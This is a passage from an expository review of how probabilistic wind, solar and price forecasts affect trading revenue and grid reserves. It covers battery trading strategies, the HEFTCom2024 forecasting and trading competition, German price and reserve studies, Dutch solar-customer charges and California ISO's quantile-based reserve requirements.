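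This strategy can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose the price averages 50 euros in the cheap hour and 100 euros in the expensive hour. The two prices are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10 euros. The trader sets the limits at the 75% and 25% quantiles, and the battery loses no energy.

| Forecast | Highest price for buying | Lowest price for selling | Chance of trading | Average profit per MWh |
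|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation of 10 euros | 56.7 euros | 93.3 euros | 56% | 33 euros |
| False standard deviation of 20 euros | 63.5 euros | 86.5 euros | 83% | 44 euros |
| No price limits | none | none | 100% | 50 euros |

Nearly every trade would be profitable here, so the limits mostly block good trades. Trading on the false forecast earns more because its wider limits block fewer of them. When Hirsch and Ziel simulated smaller price gaps and more volatile prices, forecasts that were too wide could reduce profit by allowing unprofitable trades. In both cases, the ranking of the forecasts depends as much on the strategy's flaws as on the forecasts' quality.

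Better strategies do not solve the whole problem, because battery trading uses only a small part of the forecast. If a battery can charge or discharge fully in one hour and its operator trades once a day, the operator needs to know only the cheapest hour and the most expensive hour after it. A forecast that identifies those two hours is as profitable as a perfect one, even if it is badly wrong about the other 22. The same forecast could perform very poorly for a four-hour battery.

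Profit is an even less reliable guide to forecast quality when the owner wants to limit risk. In the German replay, the forecasts with the best statistical scores earned the most for a battery that maximised average profit. When the battery instead maximised its profit in the worst 10% of outcomes, a model with a clearly worse score earned the most. That model underestimated the risk, and daily profit fell below its predicted 10th percentile on about 32% of days. The battery earned more because it was taking more risk than its owner had asked for.

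Anyone replaying past markets for a cautious owner therefore has to check whether the bad days were as rare as forecast. Hirsch and Ziel recommend doing this alongside the usual statistical scores and treating total profit as additional evidence.

Better scores did not always bring more revenue in the Dutch solar replay either. Of the three point forecasts that used weather data, the random forest scored best but earned the lowest day-ahead revenue, while the physical model scored worst and earned the highest. Visser and colleagues explain that the cost of an error depends on whether the system is short or in surplus at the time. But when they made the same model's forecasts closer to delivery, its score and revenue generally improved together.

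### Waiting for a better price

In the intraday market, a battery owner must decide when to trade, because prices for the same delivery hour keep changing until trading closes. The usual strategy is to take the most profitable combination of offers immediately rather than wait for better ones. As new offers arrive, the owner looks for trades that improve on that position, and never accepts a loss.

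Hirsch and colleagues added forecasts to this strategy. In their example, a battery operator can buy energy for the second hour at 27 euros and immediately sell it for the fourth hour at 63. A buyer is forecast to offer 65 soon for the third hour, so the operator buys now and waits to sell. The price reaches 66, for a profit of 39 euros. Under the usual strategy, the operator sells at once, later switches to the third hour, and earns 37.

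For this decision, the battery's operator needs to know how high or low the price will go before trading ends, so an average of future prices would be little help. The single highest and lowest prices are hard to predict, so Hirsch and colleagues forecast the distribution of prices over the rest of the trading session. If the price is expected to be above 70 euros for a fifth of the remaining time, the operator can offer to sell at 70 and wait.

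These quantiles describe how a price moves over time, not how uncertain the forecast is, so even a trader with perfect foresight would have a distribution. On German order data from 2023 and 2024, the strategy increased profit by up to 27% for batteries that discharge in two hours and up to 42% for those that take four. These gains are relative to the usual strategy, which uses no forecast, so they do not measure the value of stating uncertainty.

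Waiting can also cause large losses. Suppose the battery's operator has sold 10 MWh at 80 euros and could buy the energy now at 45, for a profit of 350 euros. The operator waits because the forecast price is 30. If the price rises to 200 just before trading closes, the operator loses 1,200 euros. To reduce this risk, Hirsch and colleagues gradually shrink the amount the operator can leave untraded on the basis of the forecast as delivery approaches.

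They also use a stop-loss rule for severe forecast failures, which, unlike the usual kind, can trigger before a loss occurs. Each time the software makes a plan for the battery using forecasts, it calculates a second plan using only the offers in the market. If the expected profit of the forecast-based plan is higher by more than a fixed number of euros, the battery follows the market-only plan and the software stops using forecasts for all the delivery hours then on sale.

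The rule protects against implausibly good forecasts. With a threshold of 1,000 euros, for example, it would reject a plan with a forecast gain of 2,000 euros when the market offered 350. It would not have prevented the loss of 1,200 euros in the earlier example, because waiting for a price of 30 was forecast to gain only 150 euros more than buying at 45. The gradual reduction protects against ordinary forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

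## A live competition in forecasting and trading

In the Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition of 2024, contestants had to forecast and bid before each day's auction, so they could not use hindsight as traders can in replays of past markets. They made simulated trades against real prices for three months.

Browell and colleagues, who organised the competition, gave every team the same 3.6-gigawatt portfolio to trade. It combined Hornsea 1, a 1.2-gigawatt wind farm off the English coast, with about 2.4 gigawatts of solar panels in the east of England. By 09:20 UTC each day, teams submitted nine quantiles of output, from 10% to 90%, for every half-hour of the next day, along with the quantity they wanted to sell. The organisers ranked forecasts by average pinball score and trading by total revenue. They supplied two weather forecasts and let teams use any other data.

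More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least one entry, and 24 finished. Those that dropped out had typically done badly early on. Most contestants had studied or worked in the energy sector, so the final ranking compares competent forecasters.

### The revenue rule in use

The organisers scored trading with the quadratic formula described earlier, in which each megawatt-hour of a team's own imbalance (output minus the quantity sold) moved its imbalance price by 0.07 pounds per MWh. If s is the price spread before this effect, an imbalance of d MWh earns s × d − 0.07 × d² pounds more than selling the exact output. The best imbalance is therefore s/0.14. For an expected spread of 14 pounds, that is a surplus of 100 MWh, which gains 700 pounds if the spread is as expected but loses 2,100 pounds if it is −14 pounds.

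Suppose a team thinks the spread has a 60% chance of being 14 pounds and a 40% chance of being −14 pounds. The expected spread is 2.80 pounds, so the team should aim for a surplus of 20 MWh, which would gain 28 pounds on average. A team that treated the 14-pound spread as certain would aim for 100 MWh and lose 420 pounds on average.

Under this kind of rule, as derived earlier, a bidder who cares only about average revenue needs just the mean output and the mean spread. The competition therefore can't show how much an output distribution is worth to a trader, even though every team had to produce one.

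### Forecast accuracy, bidding and revenue

The table shows selected teams, along with the revenue from selling the exact output and the revenue from choosing the best bid when output and prices are known.

| Team | Average pinball score | Revenue | Usual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK (1st in trading) | 22.18 MWh | 88.88 million pounds | A direct prediction of the best bid |
| Rnt (2nd) | 24.64 MWh | 88.29 million | Its median forecast |
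| GEB (3rd) | 25.16 MWh | 88.18 million | Its output forecast, later adjusted for the expected spread |
| UI BUD (4th) | 23.18 MWh | 88.07 million | Mostly its median forecast |
| Ihubex (7th) | 29.22 MWh | 87.64 million | Its output forecast, adjusted using price forecasts |
| Perfect output forecast | 0 | 92.0 million | The exact output |
| Output and prices both known | 0 | 105.2 million | The best possible bid |

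Among teams with a score below 31 MWh, each extra megawatt-hour of pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 less revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). Browell and colleagues excluded one outlier from this estimate, a team that scored 25.74 MWh but earned only £85.71 million. The estimate may also overstate the effect of accuracy, because teams that forecast well probably made fewer bidding mistakes too.

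SVK, GEB and Ihubex each earned over 500,000 pounds more, about 0.6% of revenue, by bidding strategically than they would have by selling their own median forecasts. No other team gained more than 150,000 pounds this way. According to the regression, a team would have needed to improve its forecast by more than 10% to gain 500,000 pounds through accuracy alone.

A perfect output forecast would have earned 3.1 million pounds more than SVK did, and knowing the prices as well would have added another 13.2 million. Price uncertainty therefore cost much more than the output error remaining in the best forecasts. Knowing a spread of s in advance is worth s²/0.28 pounds per half-hour, so 13.2 million over the competition's roughly 4,320 half-hours implies a typical spread of about 29 pounds per MWh.

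Very little of the 13.2 million pounds was attainable, because the spread depends largely on the next day's system imbalance, which is extremely hard to predict before the auction. A gain of 500,000 pounds is only about 4% of the total. The total also depends on the competition's simple price rule. Under that rule, the best imbalance for a spread of 100 pounds is 714 MWh in a single half-hour. The real price would probably not respond linearly to a deviation of that size, and Browell warned in 2017 that a seller large enough to move prices would also have to consider the regulator's opinion.

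### How the winner chose its bids

SVK's members describe their method in Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026), *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*. They used gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. They trained separate models for wind and solar, and for each of three weather forecasts, one of them from Norway's weather service. In a test on 2023 data, adding the Norwegian forecast improved their score by 8%.

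Each model predicted nine quantiles. For each quantile of wind output, a regression combined all 27 predictions from the three wind models, and another did the same for solar. If one weather forecast was missing, the software filled the gap with predictions from the other models.

SVK then added the wind and solar quantiles and adjusted the result. Simply adding them makes the range too wide, unless wind and solar always fall short together. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 30 and 40 MWh, the 10% quantile of the total is 64 MWh below the mean, but adding the two 10% quantiles puts it 90 MWh below. SVK's adjustment helped very little. GEB combined the full distributions as if wind and solar errors were independent, which improved its score by only 0.8% compared with simple addition.

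For trading, SVK calculated what the best bid would have been in each past half-hour, given the actual output and prices. If output had been 600 MWh and the spread 14 pounds, for example, the best bid was 500 MWh. The team then trained another gradient boosting model to predict the best bid from its output forecasts, the calendar and average prices, without forecasting the spread separately. The model's bids were on the profitable side of SVK's median forecast in 56% of half-hours, which was enough for a gain because the model could also vary the size of its bids.

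Olauson and colleagues attribute their trading win mainly to the accuracy of their forecasts, though they note that they earned more than the trend predicted. Accuracy probably explains their lead over most teams. But they beat Rnt by only 590,000 pounds, and more than 500,000 pounds of their revenue came from strategic bidding. If they had sold their median forecast instead, they would have beaten Rnt by less than 90,000 pounds or lost.

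GEB used a simpler method, assuming that the spread in each half-hour of the next day would equal the average at that time of day over the previous two months. If that average was −7 pounds, GEB sold 50 MWh more than its expected output. This worked because the spread followed a weak daily pattern, tending to be negative in the early morning and positive in the late evening.

### Forecasts unlike the rest of the market's

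Rnt came second in trading while mostly selling its median forecast. It was the only team in the forecasting top ten that did not use decision trees. It trained its own AI weather models on data from weather stations, radar and satellite images, and on the starting conditions of conventional weather models. The models' internal representation of the weather, rather than a finished weather forecast, was fed into neural networks that predicted wind and solar output.

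The revenue rule shows why an unusual forecast can pay. For a team that sells its mean forecast,

average cost of errors = 0.07 × average squared imbalance − average of (imbalance × spread)

Like the wind farms discussed earlier, a team that shares the market's errors sells its surpluses at low prices and covers its shortfalls at high ones. This makes the last term negative and raises the cost. A team whose errors are unrelated to the market's pays only the first part of the cost.

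Suppose one team's errors have a standard deviation of 90 MWh and a correlation of −0.1 with the spread, which has a standard deviation of 30 pounds. Its errors cost an average of 837 pounds per half-hour. Another team's errors are larger, with a standard deviation of 100 MWh, but are uncorrelated with the spread and cost an average of 700 pounds per half-hour. Over the whole competition, the team with the less accurate forecast would earn almost 600,000 pounds more.

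Rnt's results fit this explanation. Its imbalance was on the profitable side in 48.9% of half-hours, two percentage points more than for other teams that usually sold their median. The difference may be partly luck, because a forecast error often lasts for hours, so 90 days contain far fewer independent errors than half-hours. Some of the extra revenue would also be a real saving for the system, because a seller with a surplus during a shortage reduces the expensive balancing energy the operator has to buy.

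The advantage would shrink if many traders adopted similar weather models, because they would again share the same errors. AI weather forecasts are already entering commercial use. In *ML-based time interpolation of AIFS Ensemble for renewable energy forecasting*, Brenna Schjønberg, Parviero and colleagues (2026) feed an AI weather forecast into models of wind and solar output.

A forecast that differs from the others is also useful to a trader who combines them. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the error by 13%. In *Collaborative Forecasting Platform*, Carstens, Andrade and colleagues (2026) found that combining outside forecasts reduced the error of the existing point forecasts for Belgian offshore wind and solar power by 6 to 8% and improved a probabilistic score by 7 to 14%.

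### Training forecasts for revenue

GEB later tested whether a model trained directly on revenue would have earned more. Under the competition's rule, output and spread errors can cancel each other out:

cost of missing the best bid = 0.07 × (output error − spread error / 0.14)²

An output forecast that is 50 MWh too high costs 175 pounds by itself, as does a spread forecast that is 7 pounds too high. Together they cost nothing, because the first raises the bid by 50 MWh and the second lowers it by 50 MWh. If the output forecast is 50 MWh too high but the spread forecast is 7 pounds too low, both errors raise the bid and the cost is 700 pounds. Training a model on revenue can therefore favour errors that cancel, even if this makes each forecast less accurate.

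The table shows GEB's results, as reported in *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power*.

| Method | Revenue, February–July 2023 | Revenue, competition period |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the median output forecast | 305.94 million pounds | 87.62 million pounds |
| Sell a forecast trained on squared error | 306.26 million | 87.63 million |
| Adjust that forecast for the two-month average spread | 307.26 million | 88.00 million |
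| Use a neural network trained to predict the spread accurately | 306.37 million | 87.76 million |
| Use a neural network trained for revenue | 307.75 million | 88.12 million |

The two neural networks received the same inputs, so comparing them is the best test of training for revenue. In the competition period, the revenue-trained network earned 360,000 pounds (0.4%) more than the other network, but only 120,000 pounds more than the two-month average, which needs no neural network. It closed 3% of the revenue gap between selling the median and making the best possible bid.

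The competition period is the fairer of the two tests, because GEB trained its models for the 2023 test on all the remaining data, including later months. But GEB designed the revenue-trained network after the competition, so the network was not tested live as the original bids were.

In theory, training for revenue should not help under this rule. If the output and spread forecasts were both correct means based on the same information, no other bid could earn more on average. The gain must come from flaws in the separate forecasts, or from chance. Training for revenue may help more where the price responds less smoothly and the two means are no longer enough to determine the best bid.

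The choice between the mean and the median also made little difference here. A forecast trained on squared error, which estimates the mean, earned only 10,000 pounds more than the median forecast in the competition period.

### Losses in the worst half-hours

The organisers ranked trading by total revenue, so teams had no reason to avoid large losses. The next table shows the teams' revenue in their worst half-hours. It includes quantopia, an entry from the organisers, who kept its method secret for commercial reasons.

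| Team | Energy sold in advance, as a share of output | 5% quantile of revenue per half-hour | Average revenue in the worst 5% of half-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 101% | −591 pounds | −4,547 pounds |
| Rnt | 99% | −43 pounds | −4,657 pounds |
| GEB | 101% | −114 pounds | −4,347 pounds |
| Ihubex | 104% | −818 pounds | −5,518 pounds |
| quantopia | 96% | −26 pounds | −3,431 pounds |

Most strategic bidders sold more than they produced. This is risky because the imbalance price can rise much further above the day-ahead price than it usually falls below it. Selling 100 MWh too much gains £300 when the imbalance price is £10/MWh below the day-ahead price, but loses £10,700 when it is £100/MWh above. One such loss cancels the gain from about 36 ordinary half-hours.

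Strategic bidding could also reduce risk. The organisers' entry, quantopia, usually aimed for a surplus. It earned 87.96 million pounds, 1% less than SVK, but its average loss in the worst half-hours was a quarter smaller. SVK's average loss in its worst half-hours was slightly smaller than Rnt's, even though Rnt did not bet on the spread.

The competition did not reward teams for using their output distributions to limit such losses. But Browell and colleagues published every team's submissions, so researchers could test the same quantile forecasts with a limit on losses, or under dual pricing, and measure how much the distributions would have added.

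### A broken cable and unexpected shutdowns

On 19 January 2024, a fault in Hornsea 1's export cable reduced the power the wind farm could deliver. Its operator reported the fault publicly, but neither the organisers nor the contestants were monitoring such notices. The competition began on 1 February, and the organisers restarted it on 20 February after discovering the problem.

Many teams still struggled to adapt because their models were trained on years in which strong wind meant high output, and their quantiles reflected past weather errors rather than a broken cable. Teams with a separate wind forecast could cap it at the reported limit, as SVK did, but adapting was harder for teams that forecast wind and solar together. The organisers' benchmark did not account for the fault and earned 82.23 million pounds. It trailed the winner by more than ten times the 500,000 pounds that successful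 strategic bidding brought.

No team predicted the shutdowns caused by negative prices either. On 23 March, Hornsea 1 stopped generating for seven hours because its owner would have been exposed to negative wholesale prices. Similar shutdowns followed in April, and negative prices affected 37 hours of the competition in all.

A probabilistic forecast based only on the weather can be badly wrong in such hours. Suppose the weather points to 500 MWh, but there is a 20% chance that a negative price will shut the farm down. If we ignore other uncertainty, the mean output is 400 MWh and the 10% quantile is zero. A weather-only model might put that quantile at 420 MWh.

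The competition made these shutdowns more expensive than they need to be in practice, because teams could choose a quantity but not a minimum price. If a team sold 500 MWh at −10 pounds per MWh and the portfolio then produced nothing, it paid 5,000 pounds in the auction and still had to buy 500 MWh at the imbalance price. A real seller could refuse to sell below zero, and the farm's own trader would also know the price at which its turbines stop.

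### The missing intraday market

The competition excluded Britain's intraday market, so teams could not correct their bids when the weather forecast changed. This probably made output errors more expensive than in real trading. It also deprived teams of useful information about the price spread.

In *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) added the prices and volumes of recent intraday trades to models that already used public data on demand, wind, solar and power station outages. On British data from 2020 to 2023, this reduced the pinball loss of spread forecasts by 7.5% when they were made an hour before delivery and by 20% when they were made just before trading closed, 15 minutes before delivery.

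One of their models estimates the probability that the system will be short, then forecasts separate price distributions for shortage and surplus. The combined distribution can have two peaks, with the mean in a range where prices rarely occur.

The most accurate forecast arrives when there is little left to trade. An hour before delivery, the median volume still to be traded for a half-hour delivery period was 434 MWh. With 30 seconds of trading left, it was 12 MWh, and in 18.5% of half-hours nobody traded in those 30 seconds. A small solar plant might still correct its position that late, but the competition's portfolio could produce up to 1,800 MWh in a half-hour, and an error of 100 MWh would have been about eight times the median volume left. Stylpnopoulos and colleagues point out that a late forecast is still useful for deciding whether to stay out of balance and for operating plants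 or batteries.

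## What operating markets show

Contestants in the 2024 competition made simulated trades at real prices. In an operating market, forecast errors change prices and power station schedules, but nobody can rerun the day with a different forecast. Market records can therefore show how errors affect prices, reserves and household bills, but working out what a probabilistic forecast would have saved is much harder.

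### How far an error moves the price

Goodarzi, Perera and Bunn (2019), in *The impact of renewable energy forecast errors on imbalance volumes and electricity spot prices*, studied almost 35,000 quarter-hours of German trading in 2014. Kulakov and Ziel (2019), in *The Impact of Renewable Energy Forecasts on Intraday Electricity Prices*, used hourly prices from the joint German and Austrian market in 2016 and 2017. Both used regression to estimate how the price changes with one factor when the others stay the same. The table shows how the intraday price changes when output is 1,000 MW above the forecast.

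| Study | Extra wind | Extra solar |
|---|---|---|
| Goodarzi and colleagues, 2014 | −3.36 euros per MWh | −2.28 euros per MWh |
| Kulakov and Ziel, linear model, 2017 | −2.09 euros per MWh | −2.73 euros per MWh |

Per megawatt, wind errors had the larger effect on the price in 2014 and solar errors in 2017. The difference may come from the models, since Kulakov and Ziel's includes the day-ahead price for the same hour, while the other uses the previous day's price. The typical wind error still moved the price more than the typical solar error in both periods. In Kulakov and Ziel's data, the average wind error was about 1,000 MW, three times the average solar error, so a typical wind error moved the price by about 2 euros and a typical solar error by about 90 cents.

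These errors explain only a small part of why intraday prices differ from day-ahead prices. In 2017 the average gap was 4.88 euros. A linear model that used the actual wind and solar errors still missed the intraday price by 4.28 euros on average, only 12% less. Power station failures and errors in demand forecasts also move the price. Traders may have had better forecasts than the published ones that the study used, in which case they already expected part of each measured error.

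Forecast errors give fairly good evidence of how errors affect prices, because a competent forecaster would already have removed any predictable part. But the price can also affect the error. Some wind farms shut down when prices fall below zero, as Hornsea 1 did during the competition, so their output falls short of the forecast. This hides part of the usual effect, in which a shortfall raises the price. Prices were negative in 6.3% of the quarter-hours that Goodarzi and colleagues studied.

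### Why the same error can cost more

The effect of a forecast error on the price depends on how steeply the cost of supply rises at that moment. In an ordinary hour, many similar plants compete to cover a 1,000 MW shortfall in wind power, and the price might rise from 50 to 52 euros per MWh. When supply is tight, most of those plants are already running, and using the next available ones to cover the same shortfall might raise the price from 150 to 190 euros.

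The supply curve can also be steep when demand is very low, because some owners would rather pay buyers than shut down a slow plant for a few hours. In Kulakov and Ziel's illustrative market, a 2,500 MW error moves the price more when demand is 5,000 MW than when it is 23,000 MW.

Goodarzi and colleagues used quantile regression to test whether forecast errors matter more at high prices. This method estimates how a factor affects a chosen quantile of the price instead of its average.

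| Effect of 1,000 MW more than forecast | 5% quantile of the price | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | −3.26 euros | −3.38 euros | −3.51 euros |
| Solar | −1.48 euros | −2.06 euros | −4.57 euros |

A solar forecast error moved prices at the top of their range three times as much as prices at the bottom, while a wind error had nearly the same effect across the range. An extra 1,000 MW of demand raised the price by 75 cents at the top and 46 cents at the bottom. The evidence that forecast errors cost more in tight hours is clear for solar but weak for wind.

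Kulakov and Ziel instead took the supply curve from each day-ahead auction, shifted it by an amount based on the wind and solar forecast errors, and found the new price where it crossed demand. With this method, the same error changes the price more where the curve is steep than where it is flat. On its own, the method predicted prices slightly worse on average than the linear model. Their best combination of methods reduced the average price error from 4.28 to 4.19 euros, so allowing for a curved response improved predictions by only about 2%.

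It is less clear whether a shortfall moves the price more than a surplus of the same size. Kulakov and Ziel conclude that it does, because operators may have to start expensive reserve plants. But under their published formula and coefficients, a 1,000 MW surplus of wind shifts the curve by 395 MW, while an equal shortfall shifts it by only 58 MW. They also cite earlier work by Ziel that found no significant difference.

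They then estimated the effects of growing wind and solar capacity, assuming that forecast errors grow in proportion to the variability of output. If capacity doubles, errors grow by 90% when the new plants' output has a correlation of 0.8 with the old plants' output, and by 41% when there is no correlation. Price volatility rose in both models they tested, and rose faster in the one that used the auction curves.

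For a single plant's owner, the direction of forecast errors can matter more than their size. *Forecasting Accuracy and Portfolio Effect Impact on Renewable Power Plant Imbalance Costs* (Grants, Baltputnis and colleagues, 2025) found that solar forecasts were more accurate than wind forecasts but led to higher imbalance costs, because they were systematically too high. Suppose a shortfall costs 50 euros per MWh and a surplus 20, as in the earlier example of dual pricing. A forecast that is always 1 MWh too high costs 50 euros, while one that misses by 1.2 MWh, equally often in each direction, costs 42 on average. The owner can correct a steady bias without a probabilistic forecast.

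### Germany's shrinking reserves

*Control Power and Variable Renewables* (Hirth and Ziegenhagen, 2013) reports that German wind and solar capacity doubled in five years, while the reserves that grid operators contracted fell by 20% and the cost of procuring them halved. Operators should have needed more reserves if forecast errors grow with wind and solar capacity. Each megawatt of reserve became more than a third cheaper, and by the end of the period reserves added only 0.4% to household electricity prices.

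The decline continued after that study. Hertie School's *Balance of power* summarises a later paper by Koch and Hirth, in which wind and solar energy nearly doubled from 2011 while the need for reserves and their use both fell by 50%.

One explanation for why Germany's reserves did not grow is that its four transmission system operators began to share them. Suppose one operator's area is short by 300 MW while another has a surplus of 250 MW. If each corrects its own area, they activate 550 MW of reserves, 300 upward and 250 downward. If they net the two imbalances first, they need only 50 MW. Sharing also reduces the reserves they have to hold. Four areas that each need 1,000 MW alone would need only 2,000 MW together if their errors were independent and equally large. Ocker and Ehrhart (2017), in *The “German Paradox” in the balancing power markets*, attribute the lack of growth to this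 cooperation and to changes in market design.

Shorter trading periods reduce imbalances even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose German solar output rises steadily from 10 to 14 gigawatts over a morning hour, exactly as forecast. Under an hourly contract, owners sell the average of 12 gigawatts for the whole hour. Their panels produce an average of 1.5 gigawatts too little in the first quarter-hour and 1.5 too much in the last. With quarter-hour contracts, the owners can sell 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5 gigawatts, and reserves cover only the drift within each quarter-hour.

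Koch and Hirth also point to the growth of short-term trading, which lets owners correct forecast errors before the operator has to. The regressions by Goodarzi and colleagues fit this explanation. When wind output was 1,000 MW above the forecast, the German system's imbalance changed by 24 MW in the same quarter-hour. In their equation, 76% of any imbalance remains half an hour later, so a 1,000 MW error lasting several hours would change the imbalance by roughly 100 MW. Market participants had presumably traded away most of the rest.

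*Balancing Power and Variable Renewables: A Glimpse at German Data* mentions causes unrelated to forecasting: the recession and cooperation between operators. Forecasts probably improved too, but these changes happened in the same country at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed. Still, Germany's experience shows that wind and solar power can grow without increasing the need for reserves, at least at the shares the country had reached by then.

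Forecast errors can remain expensive even when reserves fall. An owner who buys missing energy an hour before delivery still has to pay for it, and a power station still has to produce it. *Balancing power and variable renewables* (Hirth and Ziegenhagen, 2015) treats the size of reserves as one of three links between renewables and balancing. The others are the reserves that wind and solar plants can themselves supply, and the incentive that imbalance prices give owners to forecast well.

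These comparisons cover the years up to the late 2010s. Since then, German operators have joined European platforms for sharing reserves, and the day-ahead auction has moved to quarter-hour intervals. Both changes should further reduce the need for reserves. Rapid growth in solar power has the opposite effect, because one bank of cloud can affect a large share of the country's panels at once. The earlier decline is therefore not good evidence of how much reserve Germany needs in 2026.

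### What solar households pay

Most households never see an imbalance charge. Their supplier forecasts the combined demand and solar output of all its customers, pays for any imbalance, and recovers the money through its tariffs. A household's error therefore costs much less than in the simulated neighbourhood markets, where each home paid for its own imbalance.

Dutch energy suppliers used to spread the extra cost of solar customers over all their customers. When some began to charge solar households separately, the regulator ACM examined whether the extra costs were real. In *Meerkosten van klanten met zonnepanelen voor energieleveranciers*, ACM concluded in 2024 that they were, and attributed them to higher purchasing costs, higher imbalance costs, and net metering.

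Under net metering, a household can feed in a kilowatt-hour in July and take one back in December without paying for the energy. Suppose the supplier can sell the July energy for 3 cents and has to pay 12 cents for the December energy. Even with perfect forecasts, the supplier loses 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 180 euros a year for a household that nets 2,000 kWh. If its forecast of that household's feed-in is wrong by 15% on average, and each kilowatt-hour of error costs 5 cents, that adds only 15 euros a year. The real proportions depend on prices and on the supplier's customers, but a large charge can include very little for forecast error.

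The three causes together can cost a supplier up to several hundred euros a year per solar customer, according to an ACM finding that the responsible minister cited in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The minister expected all or nearly all suppliers to pass these costs on to solar households. According to another answer to the Tweede Kamer, such charges are legal as long as they reflect actual costs.

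Suppliers recover the money in two main ways, according to *Betalen voor zonnepanelen*, a guide from the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond. Some charge solar households a higher fixed monthly fee, and others charge for each kilowatt-hour fed into the grid. ACM prefers the charge per kilowatt-hour, which makes contracts easier to compare and follows the supplier's costs more closely, reducing how much some customers subsidise others.

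Even this charge does not depend on how predictable a household is. A home with only solar panels and a home with a battery that responds to changing prices pay the same if each feeds in 2,000 kWh a year, although the supplier may find the second much harder to forecast. The charge gives households a reason to feed in less, but not to keep to a forecast. The supplier still pays for the imbalance, so it still has the incentive to forecast well.

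Consumentenbond also objects that large amounts of household solar power push down electricity prices, and that it is unclear whether ACM takes this benefit into account. ACM did judge the electricity tariffs of four suppliers it examined to be reasonable, according to an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024). That judgement covered the tariffs as a whole, so it doesn't show what imbalance alone costs. This should become clearer after net metering ends, due on 1 January 2027, because the remaining charges will have to reflect purchasing and imbalance costs.

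### California's quantile-based reserve

Some grid operators already use probabilistic forecasts. The California Independent System Operator runs a real-time market for much of the western United States, where it buys flexible capacity to cover errors in the forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar output). Flexible capacity is the ability of plants and batteries to raise or lower their output at short notice.

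The older histogram method sets the requirement at the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of past errors for the same hour of the day over 180 days, so it gives the same requirement for a settled day and a stormy one. The current method uses quantile regression to predict those quantiles from the latest demand, wind and solar forecasts. In *Flexibility products in markets and operations*, Motley presented the operator's case that the new method would cover a similar share of errors with less capacity.

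California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the operator's independent market monitor, compares the two methods over a year. Coverage is the share of intervals in which the requirement was large enough, and the target is 97.5%.

| Market and direction | Histogram requirement | Regression requirement | Histogram coverage | Regression coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
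| 15-minute, upward | 1,907 MW | 1,729 MW | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| 15-minute, downward | 1,399 MW | 1,263 MW | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| 5-minute, upward | 296 MW | 282 MW | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 5-minute, downward | 315 MW | 295 MW | 97.6% | 97.2% |

In the first row, the regression reduced the requirement by 9%, but the share of intervals it failed to cover rose from 2.6% to 3.3%. An operator could also have bought less capacity by shrinking the histogram requirement. If the errors followed a normal distribution, shrinking it by about 5% would have lowered coverage as much as the regression did, so the regression would still offer a small real gain. But extreme errors are more common in these markets than a normal distribution implies, so a larger cut would have had the same effect on coverage, and the gain could disappear. A fairer test would compare the two requirements at equal coverage.

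The monitor also examined whether the forecasts helped to predict the size of the errors. The relationship was statistically significant in only 31% of intervals, and between 10% and 20% would pass by chance, because an interval counts as significant if either of two coefficients passes at the 10% level. When the regression shows no relationship, its estimate approaches the histogram's, which helps explain why the two methods performed so similarly.

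In a related test, each area in the western market has to show every hour that it has enough flexible capacity of its own. The regression was supposed to cover 95% of errors but covered only 88% to 92%, depending on the area. The operator had trained it on errors that arise over 45 to 55 minutes, then applied it to forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead. The histogram method, trained on the same data, also fell short of the target.

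The calculation can also combine information from different groups of areas, because the operator sometimes has to run the regression before it knows which areas have passed the hourly test and then applies the result to a different group. California ISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q4 2025* (2026) found that these mismatches had increased greatly in the preceding months.

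The direct savings from a smaller requirement are probably modest. Payments for capacity to cover uncertainty totaled $4.1 million in 2025. For areas that had passed the hourly test, the price of upward capacity in the 15-minute market was above zero in only 0.4% of intervals, because enough capacity was usually available.

### How cautious should an operator be?

An operator with a probabilistic forecast still has to choose which quantile to use. Covering 97.5% of forecast errors is the cheapest choice only if being short of a megawatt costs 40 times as much as holding one in reserve. When reserve is expensive, or a shortage would be easy to fix, a lower quantile is better.

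After the day-ahead auction, California ISO, the state's grid operator, checks whether enough plants will be available, and it varies the quantile of forecast uncertainty that it covers. It reports that in 2025 it added enough to the demand forecast to cover the 97.5% quantile on only 4% of days. It used the 75% quantile on 11% of days and the median on 33%, and added nothing on the rest. In May 2026 it introduced a day-ahead reserve product for the same uncertainty, initially set to cover the 90% quantile. The market monitor warns that a 97.5% target for every hour could be much too high most of the time.

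Operators also adjust point forecasts by hand. In the hour ending at 7 p.m., when solar output fades and demand is high, they raised California's demand forecast by an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, but by only 430 MW in the 5-minute market. The larger adjustment contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market. It also exceeded the regression estimate of upward uncertainty in California's own area, which averaged 1,165 MW over all hours. Operators who work with a point forecast may therefore be very cautious, but they set their margin by judgement rather than from a stated probability.

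Virtual bidders trade on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices without owning a plant. In 2025, those selling in California's day-ahead market and buying back in real time earned 92.7 million dollars before certain charges, while those trading in the opposite direction lost 12.1 million. Day-ahead prices were therefore often higher than real-time prices at the places and times the sellers chose. Such trading can bring the two prices closer together, but the sales also replaced some physical plants in the day-ahead schedule, so the operator had to reserve more real capacity afterwards.

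### Other grids, and a simulated test

Elia, the Belgian grid operator, has calculated its reserve needs daily since 2020, based on the conditions expected for the next day. If a grid needs 600 MW of reserves on four days out of five and 1,000 MW on the fifth, a fixed requirement has to be 1,000 MW to be safe every day, while a daily one averages 680 MW. Achieving that lower average depends on recognising in advance which days need more reserves.

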